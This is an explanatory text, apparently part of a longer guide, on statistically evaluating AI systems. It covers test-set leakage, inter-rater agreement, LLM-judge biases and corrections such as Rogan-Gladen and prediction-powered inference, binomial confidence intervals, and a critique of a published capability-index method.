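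Searching only for exact copies misses near-duplicates. Tsymboi and colleagues used MinHash, a quick way of finding texts that share many short fragments, to remove training examples that overlapped with their test set. The insurer should also keep all claims from one accident, and preferably from one customer, together in either the training data or the test data. The team usually can't inspect the training data of a vendor's language model, so recent private letters are safer than public test questions. Test letters can also leak if someone pastes them into the prompt as examples.

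Near-duplicates within a test set reduce its effective size. If cases come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, a test of 100 letters, each written in five versions, has 500 cases, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 167 independent cases. Calculating the confidence interval from whole groups, for example by resampling the 100 letters in a bootstrap, accounts for this.

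A collection of past failures reveals faults, but the number of faults doesn't reliably indicate how often a system fails. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

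Such a collection also makes any new version look better than it is, because the old version got every case wrong by definition. A new version that makes different mistakes will seem a great improvement even if it is no better overall. The team should keep these cases as a separate check and leave them out of the estimated rate.

Synthetic inputs, written by a person or a language model, help fill gaps before launch. They have no natural frequency, so their shares have to come from the operational profile. They also tend to be tidier than real messages, and this can affect accuracy a great deal. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If the assistant scores much higher on invented letters than on real ones from the same stratum, the team should not use the invented ones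 to estimate its correctness.

A stratum can also have too few test cases to support a claim. If the assistant gets all eight of its Portuguese letters right, the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy for such letters is only 69%. The 42 images used to test the cargo-deck system are barely enough to support one overall rate, let alone a rate for each subgroup. Using more strata can also make the overall estimate worse. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried one design that divided 100 labels among 40 strata, with only two labels each for 30 of them. Halving the number of score bands reduced the error.

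The team can merge small strata that it expects to behave alike, or draw extra cases from the ones that matter. If a stratum has no test cases, no formula can recover its accuracy for the weighted mean from the test results. If that stratum is 2% of traffic, the overall rate could be anywhere in a range two percentage points wide, even if the team knew the accuracy of every other stratum exactly.

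## Deciding whether each output is right

After a team draws its test cases, it has to mark each output right or wrong, and some of those marks will be mistaken. The confidence intervals described so far don't account for these mistakes.

### Ways to mark an output

| Method | Cost and speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match or fixed rule | Almost free, instant | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
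| Executable test | Slow to write, cheap to run | Passes outputs that fail in a way nobody tested |
| Expert | About €3 a claim at the rates used earlier; days or weeks | Experts disagree, tire and change their standards |
| User feedback | Almost free, but often late | Few users respond, and many cannot recognise a wrong answer |
| LLM judge | Usually cents, seconds | Makes the same kind of mistake again and again |

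Fixed rules work well when the right answer has only one form, but they can fail when the wording varies. If a letter must give the customer's excess as €250, a program that searches for "€250" will wrongly reject a letter containing "250 euros" and wrongly accept one containing "your excess is no longer €250". Executable tests run the output or inspect its effects. For an agent that updates claims, a test can check that the right record changed, but it will miss damage to a second record unless it also checks that record.

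User feedback measures satisfaction more than correctness. For example, a customer may be happy with a letter about a payment that the policy doesn't cover. Checking letters therefore usually requires both programs, to verify amounts and policy numbers, and a person or an LLM judge, to decide whether the explanation is right.

### How far human markers agree

The simplest check on human marking is to have two people mark the same outputs separately. Suppose two handlers mark 200 replies. Both accept 170, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the replies, which sounds good. But each handler accepts 180 of the 200, and two people who accepted 90% of replies at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the handlers got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

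κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

By a common convention, kappa values above about 0.4 show "moderate" agreement and values above about 0.6 show "substantial" agreement. The low kappa here reflects a real problem, because the two handlers hardly agree on what an error is. Of the 30 replies that at least one handler rejected, both rejected only 10.

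Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two markers and missing marks, and the intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. *Metric Match* (2026) lists both among the measures researchers use to compare LLM judges with people, along with Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. Rank correlations can hide a constant bias, since a marker who gives every reply one point too many still puts them in the right order.

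Two handlers with the same training may make the same mistake, so high agreement between them does not show that their marks are right. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers often confused one criterion with another, and in one case valued length and apparent effort above accuracy. Over two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

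### Standards that shift during marking

Markers also change their criteria as they read more outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and compares it to teachers revising a marking scheme once they see which errors students commonly make. It suggests re-marking earlier outputs after the criteria change. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts among domain experts, lay users and language models. After seeing outputs, some participants added criteria about formatting and readability, while other kinds of criteria became rarer. These participants may have been learning what matters, or just reacting to the examples they saw.

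If the marking criteria change during the deciding test, the first and last hundred replies are in effect two different tests. As with the specification limit, the team should use a pilot to settle the criteria before that test. To check that the markers apply them consistently, the team can mix 20 replies from the first day into the last day's pile without telling the markers.

### How wrong labels limit the score

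Suppose the handlers' labels for the claims classifier are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the classifier's own mistakes. Even a perfect classifier would then score only 95%. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected score is

0.95θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

The second term accounts for cases where a wrong label makes a wrong decision look right. A classifier that is right on 94% of claims would score about 89.6% and appear to miss a 90% requirement. It would need a true accuracy of 94.4% to score 90%. No classifier could score high enough to meet a 96% requirement, however many claims the team tested.

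Wrong labels can also make the score too high. A classifier trained on the same handlers' decisions may learn their mistakes, and the test then counts those shared mistakes as right answers.

If a third handler decided whenever two handlers disagreed, the 5% error rate would fall to about 0.7%, provided their mistakes were independent. The real gain is smaller because handlers tend to make mistakes on the same hard claims. Rechecking only the cases where the system disagreed with the label takes less work, but it corrects labels only in the system's favour. With 5% of labels wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would score 81% after such a recheck.

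### LLM judges and their biases

An LLM judge can mark thousands of replies for less than an expert would charge for a hundred, which helps explain why about half the teams that answered Pan and colleagues' question about evaluation used one. But a judge's mistakes are systematic, so they don't average out as it marks more replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study, tested whether swapping the order of two similar answers changed the verdict. Only GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders more than 60% of the time. The judges also tended to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text was repetition.

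Later judges have the same faults to a lesser degree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of several sizes and releases on four datasets. Stronger judges had less position and length bias, but still had some. Upgrading to the next release of a commercial model brought no reliable gain. Asking the same judge several times and pooling the verdicts helped little when its errors were correlated.

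A judge's verdicts may depend little on the marking criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the replies unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but the judge tested reversed only 17% of its verdicts on one model's replies and 32% on another's. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates.

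Removing a known bias from an LLM judge can make its results less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length made rankings worse on a set of summaries, because people had also scored the longer ones higher. The alternative is to leave the judge as it is, measure its errors against human marks, and correct the final figure.

### Correcting the pass rate

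Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that marks replies right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong replies that it rejects. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will on average pass

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The second term counts the wrong replies that the judge lets through. Solving for θ gives

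true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% passes 85% of 5,000 replies from the insurer's assistant. The corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.75, or about 87%. The raw figure was too low because the judge rejected more right replies than it passed wrong ones. For a worse assistant with only 60% of its replies right, the raw figure would be too high, because the same judge would pass 65%.

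In practice, the insurer has to estimate the two error rates. It asks handlers to mark 300 replies drawn at random from the same traffic, and runs the judge on them as well:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers accept | 247 | 13 | 260 |
| Handlers reject | 8 | 32 | 40 |

This gives a sensitivity of 247/260 = 95% and a specificity of 32/40 = 80%. With only 40 wrong replies, however, the 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 65% to 90%. Lee and colleagues allow for this by giving the corrected rate the variance

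[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies marked only by the judge. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ right replies, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, but the adjustments hardly matter here.

| Treatment of the judge's errors | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
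| Ignored | 84.0% to 86.0% |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 85.3% to 88.0% |
| Corrected, with error rates estimated from 300 replies | 82.7% to 90.7% |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 86.7%. This judge would still look trustworthy by the usual standard, because it agrees with the handlers on 93% of the 300 replies, with a kappa of 0.71. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using raw scores just because agreement is high. In one simulation with a strongly biased judge whose kappa was 0.81, the test falsely found a difference between two equal systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

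The last interval is slightly wider than the one the team would get by ignoring the judge. Counting only the handlers' 260 acceptances out of 300 gives a margin of ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.0 from the correction. Having the judge mark more replies would not help much, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 300 human marks.

Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human marking alone. If the system is right 90% of the time and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

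### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction wastes information, because it uses the handlers' marks to estimate the judge's errors but makes no use of the share of replies they accepted. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, uses that share too. It works as follows:

1. The judge marks a large random set of replies. It passes 85% of the 5,000.
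2. The handlers and the judge both mark a small random set. The handlers accept 260 of the 300 (86.7%), and the judge passes 255 (85%).
3. The team works out the judge's bias on the small set, which is 85% − 86.7% = −1.7 points.
4. The team subtracts this bias from the judge's pass rate on the large set: 85% + 1.7 = 86.7%.

In symbols, with f for the judge's mark, Y for the human mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong), N replies in the large set and n in the small one, the estimator is

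θ̂ = (mean of f over the N replies) − (mean of f − Y over the n replies)

The judge passed the same share of each set, so the estimate equals the handlers' rate. If it had passed only 83% of the large set, the estimate would have been 84.7%.

The variance is the sum of one term for each set:

Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n

The first term is 0.1275/5,000 = 0.000026. The judge and the handlers differ on 21 of the 300 replies, which gives a variance of 0.0697, so the second term is 0.0697/300 = 0.000232. The square root of their sum is 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 86.7% ± 3.1 points, or 83.5% to 89.8%.

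The interval is valid even with a poor judge, because the judge's bias is the same on average in both random sets and cancels out. A poor judge only widens the interval. If the judge's marks were coin tosses, the margin would be ±7.0 points, much wider than the margin from the human marks alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids that loss by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ̂ = (mean of Y over n) + λ × (mean of f over N − mean of f over n)

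With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when λ is Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which the team estimates from the marks. This λ is 0.64 in the example and would be close to zero for a useless judge.

| Method, using the same 300 human marks | Margin of error | Human marks needed without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks only | ±3.8 points | 300 |
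| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.0 points | 280 |
| PPI | ±3.1 points | 450 |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points | 580 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals from raw judge scores missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

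Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity can still be useful. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to adjust the requirement instead of the score. This judge passes 95% of right replies and 20% of wrong ones, so a requirement of 90% right replies becomes a requirement that it pass 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5% of replies, plus a margin for uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, PPI usually detected good systems more often, but the paper's method makes it easier to see whether the problem is the judge rejecting right replies or accepting wrong ones.

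### How many human marks a judge saves

When there are many judge marks, they reduce the number of human marks needed by a share of roughly ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule and shows that, for right-or-wrong marks, no other unbiased method using the same verdicts can save more in large samples. In the insurer's example, ρ² is 0.51, so the judge roughly halves the number of human marks needed.

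In Arawjo's simulations, adding the judge's marks gave the same precision as having about 1.5 times as many human marks when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6. Below 0.2, the judge was not worth using. Arawjo advises at least 30 human marks for each system, and the accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

Judges can fall well short of these levels when predicting which answer people will prefer. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human preferences. If people chose each side about equally often, ρ² would be about 0.13, which would reduce the number of human marks needed by about one in eight. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' comparison, a standard calculation using the human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges did not reduce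 the number of human votes needed. It should be easier to judge whether a letter gives the right amount than to predict which of two good answers someone will prefer.

Results for translation are more encouraging. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested PPI on six collections of translations that already had human scores. Intervals based only on an LLM metric were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With PPI, intervals using the same metric contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. When a team compares two systems on the same inputs, the amount of human scoring PPI saves depends on how well the judge predicts the difference between the systems' human scores, so a judge that predicts each system's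 scores well may still save little.

### When the corrections fail

**The human-marked cases are not a random sample.** Suppose the handlers had marked 200 replies from an old training collection, half of them wrong. With the same error rates as before, the judge would pass 57.5% of these, 7.5 points more than the 50% that are right. PPI would subtract those 7.5 points from 85% and give 77.5%, about 9 points below the true 86.7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 86.7%, which is Lee and colleagues' main argument for it, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the old replies as on the new ones. PPI++ is generally the better choice for a team that can draw a fresh random sample.

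Sending experts the replies the judge was least sure about also makes the sample non-random, so the team has to weight the experts' marks to account for each reply's chance of being selected. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered inference (PPI) methods for AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, but newer ones let earlier results guide which cases people mark.

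**The judge's error rates differ between versions.** Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more fluent letters, and the judge's specificity on them falls from 80% to 50%. If 85% of the new letters are right, the judge will pass about 88% of them, and correcting that figure with the old error rates will give 91%. The new version will seem four points better than the old one, although it is nearly two points worse.

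*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two LLM judges were much worse at telling right from wrong answers for Gemma than for Qwen, and their raw scores put Gemma about 12 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human marks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when this value is low or differs between models.

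The same problem arises between strata. If the judge misses more errors in Portuguese letters, PPI can still give the right overall rate from a random sample of all letters, but a claim about Portuguese letters requires human marks on those letters.

**The human marks are wrong or too few.** Every correction treats the human marks as the truth, so the result includes the handlers' mistakes. A small sample can also make the judge look too accurate. If the judge and the handlers agree on all 30 replies, PPI treats the judge as perfect, although by the rule of three it could be wrong on up to 10% of replies. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the marks, one in each direction.

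The team should also tune the judge on different cases from those it uses for the correction, or it will underestimate the judge's errors. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) did this when it used a language model to extract information from papers, refining the prompts on 26 papers and measuring accuracy on 125 others.

**The judge changes.** A vendor may update the model behind a judge, or a colleague may edit its prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated such a change by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two. If scores drop after a change like that, the team could wrongly conclude that the assistant got worse. As long as the assistant has not changed, the team can run the new judge on the stored human-marked replies to get its error rates without further human work.

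**The judge favours its own family.** Estimates of this bias vary widely. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one dataset, judges rated their own answers between 38% lower and 90% higher than other judges did. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges favoured smaller models of their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a third was biased against them by 2.8 points.

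A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons do not separate better quality from family bias. Adding judges from other families does not solve this problem, because model judges can agree with one another and still differ from people, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. The team doesn't need to know the cause of the preference to make a release decision. It can have people mark a random sample of each system's outputs and apply PPI to each system separately, which removes the judge's average bias whatever its cause.

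## From test results to a pass or fail verdict

After marking its test cases, a team has a count of right decisions, such as 460 out of 500, and a limit to compare it with. The hypothesis test described earlier turns the count into a verdict. A team can reach the same verdict by calculating a lower confidence bound and releasing the system only if the bound is above the limit. Managers usually find the bound easier to follow because it is in the same unit as the requirement. But teams can calculate the bound in several ways, and on a small test the results can differ enough to change the verdict.

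### Five ways to calculate an interval

In these formulas, the system gets x of the n test cases right, p̂ = x/n is its score, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Most textbooks teach the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 95% Wald interval assumes that scores from repeated tests follow a bell curve, and it uses the observed score, p̂, to estimate the width of that curve. This works badly when the score is very high. If a system gets all 50 cases right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, even though 50 correct cases don't prove that the system never fails. With 49 right, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which is impossible for a score.

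The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses the same bell curve but works out its width separately for each possible true rate. It keeps every rate that is within z standard deviations of the score. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The middle of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the score is. The interval always has some width and never goes past 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend a similar interval for tests of more than 40 cases. To calculate the simplest version of it, the team adds two right answers and two wrong ones to its results and then uses the normal formula.

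The exact interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of a curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which the chance of x or more right answers would be 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which the chance of x or fewer would be 2.5%. The method covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider. In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) calculates how much longer the interval is and how many extra test cases it requires. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is strictly needed.

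A Bayesian interval needs a prior. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, then after x correct answers out of n, the true rate has a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, replaces each 1 with ½. A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability that the true rate is above a threshold, which managers tend to ask for. With the first prior, 460 correct out of 500 gives a probability of about 93% that the true rate is above 90%. That figure depends on the prior, and few teams about to release a system would consider a true rate of 5% as likely as one of 95% before testing.

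The bootstrap draws n results at random from the test's own n results, putting each one back after drawing it, and calculates the new sample's score. It repeats this a thousand times or more. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these scores. The bootstrap works for almost any metric, including those that are not simple averages, such as F1. But the new samples can contain only results already in the test. If the test has no failures, the samples have none either, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the normal interval does.

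The bottom of the 95% interval under each method is:

| Method | 49 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right | 460 of 500 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.1% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Bootstrap | 94.0% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Bayesian (all rates equally likely) | 89.6% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Wilson | 89.5% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| Exact | 89.4% | 92.9% | 89.3% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 500 cases, but it can change the verdict with 50. Suppose the insurer tested only 50 claims and released the classifier if the bottom of the 95% interval was at least 90%. This rule is meant to limit the chance of releasing a classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 90% to 2.5%. Under the normal and bootstrap methods, 48 right answers are enough to pass, and such a classifier gets at least 48 right in 11% of tests. The other three methods require all 50 answers to be right, which such a classifier achieves in 0.5%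 of tests.

### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured these errors by simulation. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

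With 100 cases, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it about 1.5 times as often as they should. Coverage was worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples per test. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage at every test size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues saw the same faults in real results. On a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics test with 15, some models' normal intervals had zero width or extended past 100%.

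The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. They therefore repeated the simulation with true rates that did not match the prior. The Bayesian intervals then generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better, especially on small tests. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

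Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal method works on tests with thousands of cases. Although their full title includes "few hundred", they don't name a number below which the method always fails, because that depends on the test. Brown and colleagues show why no single number would work. For a system that is right 99.5% of the time, the coverage of the normal 95% interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

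This happens because failures come in whole numbers. When a test has exactly one failure, the interval for the failure rate ends just above the true rate of 0.5% with 591 cases and just below it with 592. About 15% of tests have exactly one failure, and at 592 cases all of their intervals miss the true rate.

Textbooks give rules of thumb to prevent such problems. A common one is to use the normal method only if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least five. Brown and colleagues proved that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under this rule, however large the test. Requiring ten of each raises that figure only to 92.6%. Since the Wilson interval takes one line of code in standard statistical software, a team has little reason to use the normal interval for a simple success rate.

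Fewer methods give reliable intervals for more complicated tests. When cases come in groups, such as several questions about one document, the usual correction to the normal formula also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sizes, although they had again generated the data from that same model. For F1, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and they recommend another Bayesian method. A team using it counts the four possible outcomes (true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases), draws a few thousand plausible sets of underlying rates given those counts, and calculates F1 for each set.

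### A bound for one direction

When the requirement is a minimum, only the lower end of the interval matters. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower end is too strict for a team that accepts a 5% risk. That team should use the lower end of a 90% interval, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% lower bound. For 460 right answers out of 500, the exact version of this bound is 89.7%. This is below the required 90%, so the classifier fails, as it did in the earlier test, where it was two right answers short.

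A method that performs well for two-sided intervals can have an inaccurate lower bound, because errors at the two ends can cancel out. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten methods on samples of 30 cases. At high success rates, the normal method's lower bound tended to be too high, which would let bad systems pass. Wilson's tended to be a little too low, which would hold back some good ones. The Jeffreys bound was sometimes much too high when the true rate was near 100%. Their own method and two others came closest to the intended coverage for rates above 80%, but only the exact bound always achieved at least that coverage. That guarantee justifies the small loss of power in a release decision, where the aim is to cap the risk of passing a bad system.

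These formulas assume a simple random sample. For a stratified one, Liu and Kott describe a common adjustment that replaces n with an effective sample size:

n* = p̂(1 − p̂) / (variance of the weighted estimate)

In the earlier example, the insurer's team tested 250 routine letters and 250 hard ones, and the weighted estimate was 93.4%. The variance of that estimate is 0.000133, so n* is about 464. With 464 cases, a score of 93.4% and z = 1.645, the Wilson formula gives a one-sided lower bound of 91.2%, so the assistant would pass a 90% requirement.

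### A complete method and its capability index

Albertini and colleagues set out in February 2026 to take a team from a business need to a verdict. They call their method Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness, and it has four steps:

1. Agree on a specification limit with the stakeholders.
2. Draw a stratified random sample of test cases, with help from an expert in the subject.
3. Resample the results 1,000 times by bootstrap and take the 95% interval for the metric.
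4. Calculate a capability index.

The index compares the system's lead over the limit with the margin of error below its score:

index = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower bound)

The mean is the average of the bootstrap scores, which is almost the same as the ordinary score. If the requirement is a maximum, such as a limit on the false alarm rate, the formula uses the upper bound and reverses the subtractions. If the metric has both a minimum and a maximum, the team takes the smaller of the two indices.

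Albertini and colleagues call an index below 1.0 "unacceptable". At 1.0, a system has "minimum capability", and a company may consider it for non-critical uses with careful monitoring. Above 2.0, it is "excellent". They do not name the range between 1.0 and 2.0, although both systems they evaluated fell into it.

### The cargo-deck system

In the cargo-deck system described earlier, one model labels each pixel of a photograph as deck floor or object. A second model converts the floor pixels into square metres, adjusting for distance because a more distant pixel covers a larger area.

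Against a requirement of 70%, the system's estimate was correct for 35 of 42 images, or 83.3%. The bootstrap gave a mean of 83.4% and an interval from 71.4% to 92.9%, so the index was

(83.4 − 70) / (83.4 − 71.4) ≈ 1.12

Albertini and colleagues print this fraction upside down, but they used the correct version to get their result. They concluded that the company could consider deploying the system, provided it kept monitoring performance.

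The interval is easy to reproduce, and doing so shows that the verdict is fragile. With 42 images, every bootstrap score is a whole number of images divided by 42. The published lower bound is 30/42. The next possible value down is 29/42, or 69.0%, which would lower the index to 0.93. About one bootstrap run in fifty would give that lower bound because of the choice of random numbers alone.

The method used to calculate the interval matters more:

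| Method | 95% interval | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.1% to 94.6% | 1.18 |
| Bootstrap, as published | 71.4% to 92.9% | 1.12 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 70.0% to 92.2% | 1.00 |
| Wilson | 69.4% to 91.7% | 0.96 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 69.3% to 91.6% | 0.95 |
| Exact | 68.6% to 93.0% | 0.91 |

The two methods that do badly on small tests put the system above 1, while Wilson and the exact method put it in the "unacceptable" band.

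Even so, the system passes a standard hypothesis test at the 5% level. If its true rate were exactly 70%, it would get 35 or more images right in about 3.8% of tests. The one-sided exact lower bound is 71.0%, just above the 70% limit. The two results differ because an index based on a 95% interval allows a risk of only 2.5%, while the test allows 5%. In the published analysis, the bootstrap's lower bound was too high, but the two-sided interval was stricter than a 5% risk requires, so these errors roughly offset each other.

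The system therefore passed if the stakeholders had agreed to a risk of 5% and failed if they had agreed to 2.5%, but Albertini and colleagues do not report any such agreement. If the system had got 34 images right instead of 35, the 3.8% would have been 8.0%, and it would have failed at either level. By the planning formula given earlier, a system with a true rate of 83% needs about 65 images for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level.

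The sample may also be unrepresentative. The method calls for stratified sampling, but Albertini and colleagues report no strata for either system. For this system, they relied on experts' judgement that the 42 images were typical. The wrong estimates came from images with shadows, fog on the camera, or containers the same colour as the deck. If fog is more common in operation than it was among the 42 images, the system will be right less than 83% of the time.

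### The card-fraud detector

The fraud detector had a required recall of 98%. Its test data covered about 109 million transactions, of which 9,033 were fraudulent. It caught 8,951 of those and missed 82, a recall of 99.1%. The published interval runs from 98.55% to 99.67%, and the index is

(99.11 − 98) / (99.11 − 98.55) ≈ 1.98

The arithmetic is right, but the interval doesn't match the counts. For 8,951 out of 9,033, every method described above gives an interval from about 98.9% to 99.3%. The published interval is nearly three times as wide, about the width expected from a sample of 1,100 frauds. Perhaps the bootstrap used only some of the frauds, but Albertini and colleagues do not explain the difference. The company's data are private, so nobody outside the project can repeat the calculation.

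A wider interval could be justified because several fraudulent payments may come from one stolen card, and a detector that misses one of them may well miss the others. Resampling whole cards would account for this, but the published description implies that individual payments were resampled, which would treat each payment as independent.

The detector passes with either interval. With the narrower one, its index would be between 5 and 5.6, depending on the method. But the requirement set no limit on false alarms, and the index of 1.98 doesn't measure them. The detector raised 10,365 false alarms, so more than half of the payments it flagged were legitimate. That is only about one false alarm per 10,500 transactions, which the company may be happy to accept.

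### What four practitioners thought

Albertini and colleagues showed these results to four AI specialists and interviewed them for an average of 41 minutes each. Two were in charge of the systems in the case studies and had supplied the data. The other two, a research engineer and an engineer in finance, had no connection with either project.

Each specialist rated the four steps for suitability and the whole method for usefulness, ease of use and their intention to adopt it. Of the 28 ratings, 23 were "strongly agree" and five were "partially agree". All four specialists strongly agreed with using the bootstrap and confidence intervals, even though the bootstrap was a doubtful choice for 42 images.

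Their comments are more informative than the ratings. The research engineer doubted that stakeholders could name a limit for very abstract problems, and asked whether the index was worth adding, since the decision is obvious when a score is far from the limit. The engineer in charge of the cargo system noted that proportional sampling is not always right, because a team may want extra cases of a rare and changing problem such as fraud. The data scientist responsible for the fraud detector wanted all the business considerations combined in one metric. Albertini and colleagues replied that a team can calculate an index for each metric and focus mostly on the lowest index.

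Four interviews, two of them with people whose own systems had just passed, are weak evidence that others would adopt the method. The researchers also presented the method before asking for opinions, which they acknowledge may have encouraged agreement. A more serious limitation is that both systems were already in use, so neither case could show whether using the index would keep a bad system from being released. The paper also doesn't compare either verdict with how often the system was right in operation.

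### Why more test cases raise the index

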